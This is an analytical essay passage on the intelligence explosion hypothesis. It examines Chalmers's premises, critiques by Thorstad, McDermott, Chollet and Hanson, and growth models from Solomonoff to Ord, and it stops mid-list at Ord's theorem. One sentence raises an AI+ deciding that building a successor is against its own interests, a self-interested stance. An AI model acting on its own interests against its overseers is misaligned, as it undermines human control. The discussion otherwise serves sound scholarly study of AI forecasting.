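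Sceptics' motives can be suspect too. In his 1950 paper, Turing described what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, which was that thinking machines would be so dreadful that people should hope and believe they were impossible. He thought people who raised this objection needed consolation more than refutation, and suggested they look for it in the transmigration of souls. Lanier admits that his refusal to extend empathy to computers ultimately rests on "my particular faith".

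The scholars' comparison with religion is convincing for Moravec and Kurzweil, whose books promise new bodies, eternal life and the return of the dead. Kurzweil's confidence about these things deserves very little weight. The case against Good is much narrower. Suspicion is most justified where he relied on his own judgement, as when he guessed the machine's cost or claimed that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His defenders are right that critics have to answer him on those points, but the defenders also have to support his claims with something better than his confidence.

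## The argument for accelerating self-improvement, premise by premise

Good infers an intelligence explosion directly from a machine that is better than people at designing machines. By definition, such a machine could design a better one than people can. It doesn't follow that the improvement would be large, that the next machine could design a further improvement, or that any of this would happen quickly.

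To get from ordinary engineering to a runaway rise, the argument needs four premises:

1. People can build a machine that is as good as they are at designing machines.
2. Someone can extend the method that produced this machine, so that a better one follows.
3. Each gain in ability brings a gain in design ability that is at least as large in proportion.
4. Nothing outside the machine, such as the time it takes to build a factory, sets the pace.

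Someone who accepts every premise except the one about pace could still expect machines to far surpass people, though perhaps over several centuries. Without the premise about proportionate gains, machines would probably become somewhat better than the best human engineers and then stop improving.

### Chalmers's steps from AI to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, gave the argument its most careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine:

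- AI is at least as intelligent as an average person;
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person;
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all expected much faster progress. Chalmers chose longer timescales to make his premises easier to defend, so a reader could accept his whole argument and still expect nothing dramatic in their own lifetime.

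Each step holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a ban, or simple lack of interest. Chalmers was careful not to count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, because then he would have been claiming only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

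The step from AI+ to AI++ contains Good's idea. Suppose that the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator. Chalmers assumes that it is then also at least 10 per cent better at creating intelligent systems, an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis. Its creator managed to make the first AI+, so the first AI+ can make a second that is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the second can make a third, and so on. The thesis doesn't have to hold for ever. If a machine a hundred times as intelligent as a person would count as AI++, forty-nine steps of 10 per cent would be enough.

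Chalmers admits that the argument depends on how people measure intelligence. Equal percentage gains on one scale become equal additions on a logarithmic scale, where each is a smaller percentage of the total than the last. An argument that works on the first scale can therefore fail on the second. He answers that the scale has to match the ordinary idea of intelligence. That rules out some contrived scales, but the ordinary idea is too vague to distinguish a gain of 10 per cent from one of 5, which makes the proportionality thesis hard to test.

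Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines, would decide to stop. An AI+ might see that creating a successor was against its own interests, like the selfish machine Good described in 1962. People might also forbid the research. When Chalmers raised this possibility with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to stop AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

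### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the problem as one about investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computers, faster ones or better algorithms, which increase its capacity to think. The question is how large this return is, and whether it stays large when the AI reinvests it.

He returned to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, using the example of the first artificial one, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. On average, each neutron in the pile led to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. By the time the team shut the reaction down twenty-eight minutes later, the level had doubled fourteen times, to about sixteen thousand times its starting value. The growth was slow enough to control only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came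 late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The pile illustrates that the size of a return and the delay before it arrives are separate questions, though Yudkowsky did not offer it as evidence about AI. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers of uranium, but nobody understands thinking well enough to make a similar calculation for a machine.

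He described three possible outcomes. In the "intelligence fizzle", each unit of thinking returns less than a unit. For example, if the return grows only as the base-ten logarithm of the work done, 1,000 units of work yield 3, and reinvesting those 3 raises the return only to about 3.001. Millions of copies of John von Neumann would then achieve only a little more than one, and would hardly be worth building. In the "intelligence combustion", the return is slightly more than one, so AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. In the "intelligence explosion", the return is far above one and comes quickly, because the AI can rewrite its own software or get more computers without waiting for new factories.

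Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, and his main evidence was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so natural selection did not seem to need exponentially more effort to produce better brains. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". At best, it shows that intelligence did not get much harder to improve up to the human level, but an AI would be improving beyond that level.

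His other argument is stronger. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers, but have never been able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make such changes to itself, so its growth might be faster than any in economic history. This is a reason to doubt forecasts based on the past, but it doesn't establish how large the returns would be.

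### When gains compound and when they fizzle out

Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better than itself. The successor designs another, and each percentage gain is a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is a half, the gains are 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, which is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. If the fraction is one, every generation gains 10 per cent.

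| Each gain as a fraction of the last | Ability in the long run (first machine = 1) | Generations to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | Never |
| 0.9 | 2.65 | Never |
| 0.99 | About 17,300 | 65 |
| 1 | No limit | 49 |
| 1.1 | No limit | 20 |

With a fraction of a half, the process ends with a machine only 21 per cent better than the first, and with 0.9 it ends with one 2.65 times as good. Improvement peters out in both cases, although a machine 2.65 times as good as the best human engineers could still change the world a great deal.

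The row for 0.99 is more surprising because the ceiling is more than seventeen thousand times the starting level, even though returns diminish at every step. The machines take sixty-five generations to become a hundred times as good as the first, only sixteen more than they would if the gains never shrank.

This matters for a dispute between Chalmers and Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale. In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), McDermott called the argument unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine has to beat its creator by at least a fixed amount. His definitions do require this, but real machines might not improve by that amount. McDermott was right that shrinking gains like these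 have a limit, but he also needed to show that the limit is low. In this example, the limit is above a hundredfold whenever the fraction is more than about 0.98.

The table counts generations rather than years. The forty-nine generations in the row for steady gains would take ninety-eight years if each one took two years, and about four years if each took a month. Shrinking gains with short generations can therefore look much more like an explosion than steady gains with long ones.

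### Can machines match human designers?

Chalmers gave two arguments for expecting human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster.

Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out a weakness in the second argument, the one from evolution. Intelligence may almost never evolve, and people may exist only because Earth was extraordinarily lucky. People would find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved no matter how small the odds were, so their existence is weak evidence of how hard it was to evolve. By 2012 Chalmers had concluded that the case should rest mainly on brain simulation, with the argument from evolution secondary.

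Some critics object to the idea of "human-level" intelligence because they doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained, in an article on the website of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but only by comparing amounts of intelligence. *The Singularity, Again*, a blog post about another discussion of the paper, reports that one commentator suggested human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" that would not explode.

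Chalmers answered this by taking intelligence out of the argument. He needs only some ability that increases the power to create systems with more of the same ability. Programming might be one, since a better programmer can write a better programming system. If other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, rise along with it, they will explode too.

This rescues the argument but narrows its conclusion. Machines might become extremely good at writing software without becoming much better at biology, politics or war, so proponents have to show separately that each of these abilities would improve too. Chalmers thought this more plausible for science than for happiness. The starting point is also easier to reach in the narrower version, because a machine that was mediocre at most things could begin the process if it was good enough at improving itself.

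François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, raised a different objection in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that a brain's ability depends on its body, environment and culture. A child who grows up without human company does not learn to speak, and even a genius relies on language, books and colleagues. No single human brain has designed a mind greater than itself, so Chollet saw no reason to expect a single machine to do so. Turing had made much the same point in 1948 with his idea of a cultural search.

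Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that culture may be necessary for human achievements, but a chimpanzee in a human home does not learn physics, so the brain must also matter a good deal. Chalmers had already answered critics who stressed culture and the body. He said engineers could provide both, for instance by giving the AI a robot body and placing it among other intelligent systems.

These replies are effective against the claim that machines could never match people, but they give less support to the idea of one machine improving itself alone. An intelligence explosion driven by many AIs working together would resemble the growth of an industry more than the emergence of a single mind.

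### Can designers extend the method?

A method that can produce a human-level mind can't necessarily be improved to produce a smarter one. Chalmers pointed out that sexual reproduction is the standard way of making human-level intelligence, but better sex would not make the babies geniuses. He thought simulating a brain had a similar problem, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no smarter than the original. Simulated brains could still help by running faster, working in large groups, or letting researchers learn how thinking works.

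Machine learning and ordinary programming seem easier to extend. Almost every program could be better, and researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Chess is an encouraging case, because programs kept improving after they beat the human champion. A critic of the premise would have to say that human intelligence is at or near some natural maximum, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had just reached one.

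McDermott attacked this premise with a result from the theory of computing. In *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), he claims that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time even as the problems get bigger. NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check in a reasonable time. For example, it is easy to check that a proposed route visits every town on a list and is shorter than a given distance, but finding such a route can be very hard. If P = NP, every problem whose answers are easy to check would also be easy to solve. Nearly all computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP.

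McDermott's claim assumes that, to extend a method, each improved program must quickly solve every problem of a certain size in a very hard class. Human engineers can't do that, yet they have built computers, mostly with approximations and rules of thumb that work well on the cases they meet. The theorem, if correct, rules out perfect problem-solvers, but an intelligence explosion only needs an AI that is better than people at finding and using such approximations.

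McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers agreed that a single method was unlikely to lead all the way to AI++, but said he had used extendible methods only for the short step from AI to AI+. After that, he expected more intelligent systems to think of new methods. This makes the premise about extending the method fairly safe, because it covers only one modest improvement. But the argument then depends mostly on the proportionality thesis, and its defenders have to show that the machines would keep finding new methods as fast as they used up the old ones.

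### What sets the pace?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, wrote the most thorough criticism of Chalmers's argument, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He gives five reasons for doubting that intelligence would grow so quickly for so long. One is that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process.

Thorstad takes the principle from economists who had applied it to AI. If a machine can speed up nine-tenths of a job but not the remaining tenth, the whole job can never go more than ten times as fast. A faster AI would still need chips, and making them requires mines, factories and power stations. He accepts that people may learn to do all of this work faster, but he doesn't find it plausible that every step could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

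Experiments may be another bottleneck. Luuk simulated researchers who differed only in how well they chose which hypothesis to test next. When a test took one unit of time, a researcher who always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units. When a test took a hundred units, the same researcher needed 902. Luuk thinks this delay matters much less for purely digital work. His result depends partly on his assumption that intelligence never makes a test shorter. A clever scientist can sometimes shorten a test, for instance by finding a quick measurement that predicts the result of a slow one.

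Defenders have a good reply for software, because a machine can test a new program on the computers it already has. Chalmers chose a weaker example in his reply to critics, where he imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Most of that project's money went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and a being that thought faster still could not have built those plants in a second.

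Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length on their shared blog in 2008, doubted that one machine could get so far ahead. In his view, progress comes from a great many small innovations, which companies copy from one another and trade. An AI that was good at design would be one contributor to an economy of billions of people and, later, many other machines. It would do better to buy most of what it needed than to invent everything itself.

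Yudkowsky used this as his example of an intelligence combustion, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Hanson had worked out what would happen if businesses could use uploaded minds as skilled workers, and he expected the world economy to take between a month and a year to double. At one doubling a month, it would be more than four thousand times as large after a year.

The two men disagreed mainly about whether a single project could get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's model leaves out what might make such a lead possible, a mind more intelligent than a human one. Hanson could answer that nobody has shown how such a mind would stop depending on suppliers and other people's ideas. AI companies depend on a shared supply of chips and often copy one another's methods, which is some evidence for his view. That evidence would weaken if AI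 systems came to do most of each company's research, because a company could then keep its improvements to itself.

Hanson also told Chalmers that his conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since ordinary growth would vastly increase mental capacities within centuries anyway. One of his examples was the Flynn effect, the rise of about three points per decade in average scores on intelligence tests. Chalmers calculated that this would add only 90 points in three hundred years. That might be enough to reach AI+ levels of intelligence, but it would not make our descendants as superior to us as we are to mice. He thought economic and cultural growth was more powerful, but he saw no argument for expecting it to speed up so much.

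Bottlenecks and shared growth are good reasons to doubt an explosion that takes days or weeks. They are much less of a problem for Chalmers, who allowed decades for each step.

### Does each gain pay for the next?

In support of the proportionality thesis, Chalmers pointed out that the difference between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and most people design nothing of importance. He thought a 10 per cent gain in intelligence might well lead to a further gain of much more than 10 per cent.

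Thorstad found two faults in this. The example covers only the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Critics of the singularity can agree that progress was explosive then and still expect it to slow down later. Thorstad also noted that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much less able to design computers, so the example is better evidence about design ability than about intelligence. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone. But then he would have to show that Turing's design ability was only slightly better than an average person's, which seems unlikely, and that the machines Turing designed could themselves design something.

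A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered a parody that shows the same weakness more clearly. In it, people train a superteacher who is better than any existing teacher at every teaching activity. Training teachers is one of those activities, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The argument has exactly the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would believe its conclusion. A teacher who is 10 per cent better does not usually produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit how much they can improve. An AI designer can change the equivalent of the pupil's brain. That difference is important, but Good does not explain in his three sentences why it should be enough to produce an explosion.

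The best evidence against the thesis is that good ideas tend to get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars that companies spent on research. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into that research.

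Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had made a related argument in 2011 with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge and elaborate theories they need to learn anything else. They called this the "complexity brake". Kurzweil answered that the brain's design can't be very complicated, since it has to fit into the genome. But a short set of instructions can produce something that is very hard to understand, so his answer doesn't remove the problem. The complexity brake is a serious obstacle to building an AI by first explaining the brain. It applies much less to machine learning, because engineers can train a large network without understanding how it works.

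Thorstad thinks AI researchers could not escape the problem of ideas getting harder to find, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in the people working on them. That seems right, but it doesn't settle the matter, because an AI that improves itself also increases the amount of research it can do. Thorstad himself notes that several models by people who take an intelligence explosion seriously already include falling research productivity.

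His own figures show how this could happen. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about twenty-one times. Research effort rose eighteenfold over the same period, which is a little more than four doublings, so each doubling of effort kept up the pace through about five doublings of capacity. If AI systems did all the research, and five doublings of chip capacity made them at least twice as productive, progress would not slow down, even though every new idea was harder to find than the last. Harder ideas are therefore compatible with an explosion if the supply of research grows quickly enough. The example is not a forecast, because chips also need factories and face physical limits.

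The same figures affect another of Thorstad's arguments, that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022. He doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent, and he is probably right. But 33 million is about twenty-five doublings, so on the figures for chip research, AI researchers would have needed to become only thirty-two times as productive over that period to keep the pace steady.

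He also cites a study that found exponential increases in computing power but only linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction. The chess gains are linear only on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. That scale is logarithmic, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Chollet made a similar claim about science as a whole, which he regarded as a self-improving system that uses exponentially more people and money to make roughly steady progress. "Steady" is hard to define there too, because nobody has a unit for the importance of discoveries.

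Some of the arguments in favour are no better. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposed that if computers doubled in capacity every eighteen months while people put in a constant effort, improving them must have been getting easier. Thorstad replied that the effort had risen eighteenfold, so the record of Moore's law suggests that improvement was getting harder. Thorstad is right about the history, and Bostrom would need another reason to expect improvement to become easier once machines took over the work.

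Most of the dispute is about this premise, that each gain in ability brings at least as large a proportional gain in design ability. Yudkowsky raised the same issue when he asked how large the returns on reinvestment would be. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that the success of his arguments might depend largely on it, and he was a little disappointed that none of the twenty-six published commentaries on his paper had concentrated on it. Thorstad has since done so and has shown that Chalmers's evidence for the premise is thin, but not that the gains would shrink fast enough for self-improvement to peter out. To find that out, researchers would have to measure how much one generation of AI systems contributes to the next and whether that contribution holds up over many generations.

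## The mathematics of runaway growth

Whether self-improvement runs away or peters out depends on how much each gain contributes to the next, and on how long that takes. Computer scientists have written equations for this process since the 1980s, and economists have joined them more recently. Many of their models reduce to one line:

dA/dt = k × A^r

In the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, A is the capability of the machines, dA/dt is the speed at which it increases, and the constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. When r is 0, there is no feedback, and A rises by the same amount every year. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, and when r is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

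### Three kinds of growth

Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year.

| r | A after 2 years | A after 10 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | Never |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12.25 | Never |
| 1 | 2.72 | 148 | Never |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | Year 20 |
| 2 | Infinite | – | Year 2 |

If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, because the percentage gain shrinks as A rises. With r at 0.5, A grows at 50 per cent a year at the start but only 25 per cent a year by the time it reaches 4. If r is 1, the percentage gain stays the same and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the percentage gain keeps rising, growth is hyperbolic, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

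When r is 2, the solution is A = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5t), where t is the time in years. A is 2 after one year, 4 after a year and a half, and 20 after 1.9 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so A becomes infinite at two years.

The rows for 1 and 1.1 differ by only about 5 per cent after two years, so an observer with rough data could hardly tell them apart. But only the row for 1.1 ever reaches infinity, which it does in year 20.

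In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the growth of the world's population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The curve matched many centuries of history quite well. But population growth began to slow within a decade, and there are now a little over eight billion people.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone who works on these models expects machine capability to become infinite either. They expect the equation to stop matching reality before then. A hyperbola could still best describe part of the growth, just as an exponential curve describes the start of an epidemic well although nobody thinks the number of patients will grow for ever.

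### Solomonoff's artificial researchers

One of the earliest models of this kind came from Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI got its name. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined artificial computer scientists who help to make computers cheaper, so that the same budget buys more artificial computer scientists. He used two equations:

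dc/dt = R × x

d(log x)/dt = 0.1733 × c

In these equations, c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, and it starts at 1, when all the researchers are human. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. In the first equation, the community grows each year by the number of artificial researchers that the year's budget buys. In the second, the percentage improvement in computing per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose 0.1733 so that the human community alone would double computing per dollar every four years.

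Together the equations imply that the community's growth depends on c squared. Once c is large, this is the same as the case where r is 2, so the community becomes infinite at a finite date. If each year's spending could buy, at the starting price, as many artificial researchers as there were human ones, the community would become infinite in about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it would take about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one and a half, which is less than five times the original wait.

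The budget matters so little because the result depends mostly on the second equation, which is the weak part. Under that equation, doubling the number of researchers always makes chips improve twice as fast. If that were right, the eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cited would have made chips improve eighteen times as fast, but it only kept the pace steady.

Solomonoff himself wrote that infinities like this one in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He pointed to the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since earlier falls in price had needed a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He predicted instead that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in about eleven years. He compared the effect to presenting people with relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers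 within a year.

In Ord's simpler version of the model, AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of chips. They run on those chips, so each doubling halves the time they need for the next. This is the earlier example of hyperbolic growth. The doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, so chip speed in the model reaches infinity at year 4.

However, no factory can bring out a new chip in an hour. Suppose that a doubling always takes at least three months. The first four doublings are unaffected and finish after three years and nine months, so until then nobody could tell from the record of progress which version was true. The fifth takes three months instead of about six weeks, so at year 4, when the original version reaches infinity, the chips are 32 times as fast as at the start. After that, growth is exponential, with chips becoming sixteen times as fast every year.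 By year 5 they are 512 times as fast as at the start.

### How little feedback is enough

The roboticist Moravec, whose books Geraci studied, asked in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) how weak the feedback could be and still drive computer speed to infinity. He began by assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. For example, a better sorting method might double the speed by halving the work, and a better chip design might double it again. If people produce knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. But if computers produce the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, that speed becomes infinite at a finite date.

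He thought his starting assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. But weaker assumptions could still produce a singularity. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge and still becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth became exponential, with no singularity, only when he assumed that total power was proportional to knowledge.

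The same threshold appears in a series of machine generations. If successive generations run at 1, 2, 3 and 4 times the original speed, and the first takes two years, the next three take one year, eight months and six months. The sum of these times grows without limit as the series continues, so infinitely many generations would take forever. If the speeds are 1, 4, 9 and 16 instead, infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years. Speed would not have to keep growing exponentially, as in Moore's law, for this to happen, but it would have to grow by more than a fixed amount per generation.

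In a later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) showed that any value of r above 1 eventually leads to infinity, and that moving r closer to 1 only postpones the date. He then found that multiplying A by a factor that grows with the logarithm of A produces growth much faster than exponential that never reaches infinity, but that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back.

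Kurzweil preferred an equation of this type. Ord reports that, in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil proposed

dA/dt = k × A × log A

He found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. This equation follows, for example, if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of A.

Exponential growth doubles A at fixed intervals, while Kurzweil's equation squares it at fixed intervals. If k is 0.5 a year and A starts at 10, it reaches 100 after about 1.4 years, 10,000 after 2.8, 100 million after 4.2 and 10^16 after 5.5. A never reaches infinity, because that would take infinitely many squarings. With r at 1.1 and the same starting point, A would be only about 730 after 5.5 years, but it would become infinite before year 16. Whether a curve has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast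 it rises early on.

### Jones's equation

None of these models allows for the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Economists have a standard way to include it, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A now stands for the level of technology, L for the number of researchers and δ for each researcher's productivity. The other two parameters measure different kinds of diminishing returns.

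- λ (lambda) describes what economists call "stepping on toes". Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but if λ is 0.5, they make only 41 per cent more.
- β (beta) describes "fishing out", as in Thorstad's pond. The higher β is, the faster the work needed for each further percentage gain rises.

If the number of researchers stays the same and β is above zero, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to population growth, which increased the number of researchers.

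AI changes this because better software also supplies more researchers. Suppose that A is the efficiency of AI software, C is the amount of computing power, and AI systems do all the research. The amount of research labour is then C × A, since doubling the efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

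If C stays the same, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, which raises the growth rate by 52 per cent, while the harder ideas reduce it by 24 per cent. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by 15 per cent. If β were 0.8 instead, the growth rate would fall by 13 per cent with each doubling.

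This replaces the vague question behind the proportionality thesis with a slightly different one that researchers can try to answer with data. Ord points out that A here measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, because the same systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

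### Estimating the returns

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, is the best-known attempt to find out which side of the threshold AI is on. They consider what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

They give the example of a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the second doubling requires six papers and the third eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second requires only three papers and the third 4.5, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued without limit, the number of researchers would become infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in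 both cases, and the outcome depends on whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as much work as the one before.

Eth and Davidson measure this by asking how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort doubles. They call this number r, but it is roughly λ divided by β, not the exponent in the earlier equation. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. Both cross 1 at the same point, so they give the same threshold.

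For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4 from the research group Epoch, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for related fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. After allowing for other improvements, such as new capabilities and better ways of using a finished model, Eth and Davidson put the overall ratio between about 1 and 4.

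The upward adjustments are mostly judgement, and they matter because the measured range for image recognition spans the threshold. Epoch also used the number of researchers in a field as a stand-in for research effort, although some researchers contribute far more than others. A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress that the calculation attributes to researchers may have come from the larger experiments they could run. When Eth and Davidson allowed for fixed hardware, their estimate fell to between about 0.5 and 2, which leaves both outcomes possible.

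The difference between those outcomes would be large. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With a ratio of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. Growth keeps slowing, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. With a ratio of 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added a ceiling on software efficiency. In their model, the returns fall a little with every doubling and reach zero at the ceiling. They put the starting ratio between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and the ceiling between a million and 10^16 times the starting efficiency. They gave a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, but only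 about 20 per cent that more than ten years of progress would. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

### Does computing power set the limit?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and the models differ in how they account for this need. If better thinking can make up for fewer experiments, a growing number of AI researchers can keep accelerating progress on the same chips. But if every idea needs a large experiment, most of the researchers will be waiting for computer time.

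Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what it implies for Jones's equation. If the elasticity is above 1, computing power is no lasting obstacle, and an explosion still requires only that λ be greater than β. If it is exactly 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the condition is stricter because extra researchers contribute less. If it is below 1, useful research effort has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are, and an explosion would be possible only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI.

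To estimate the elasticity, they collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of computing power to employees changed as computing became cheaper compared with wages. If companies respond to a 1 per cent change in relative prices by changing the ratio by more than 1 per cent, the two inputs are good substitutes.

The result was 2.58, well above the threshold. But Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, so larger models require larger experiments. That version gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two versions lead to opposite conclusions because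 computing became much cheaper over the period, while the price of a single frontier experiment rose even faster than wages.

Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no records of how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, even though they wanted to measure the effect of changing it. They admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, in a check that calculates the price of computing differently.

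The disagreement is over whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient algorithms also let researchers repeat an experiment of a given size with less computing power. But this doesn't help in the frontier version of the model, because companies use the same efficiency gains to build larger AI systems, and the experiments have to grow with them. Extra AI researchers would overcome that limit only if they kept getting better at predicting large results from small tests.

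### Why discrete steps matter

All the equations so far treat progress as continuous, as though every improvement immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, the feedback is delayed, because developers must train a model and use it in research before they can train a better one. Ord showed in August 2026 that the length of this cycle, called the generation time, largely determines whether a singularity is possible.

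Suppose each generation takes a year and increases capability by the square of its current value. In a continuous model (r = 2, k = 1), capability would start at 1 and become infinite after one year. In yearly steps, it grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability remains finite in every year because it is always the result of a finite number of finite additions.

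The same holds for any fixed generation time, and for one that shrinks but never goes below some minimum, such as a week. Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions for a singularity:

- the generation times, added together, come to a finite total;
- the gains in capability, added together, have no limit.

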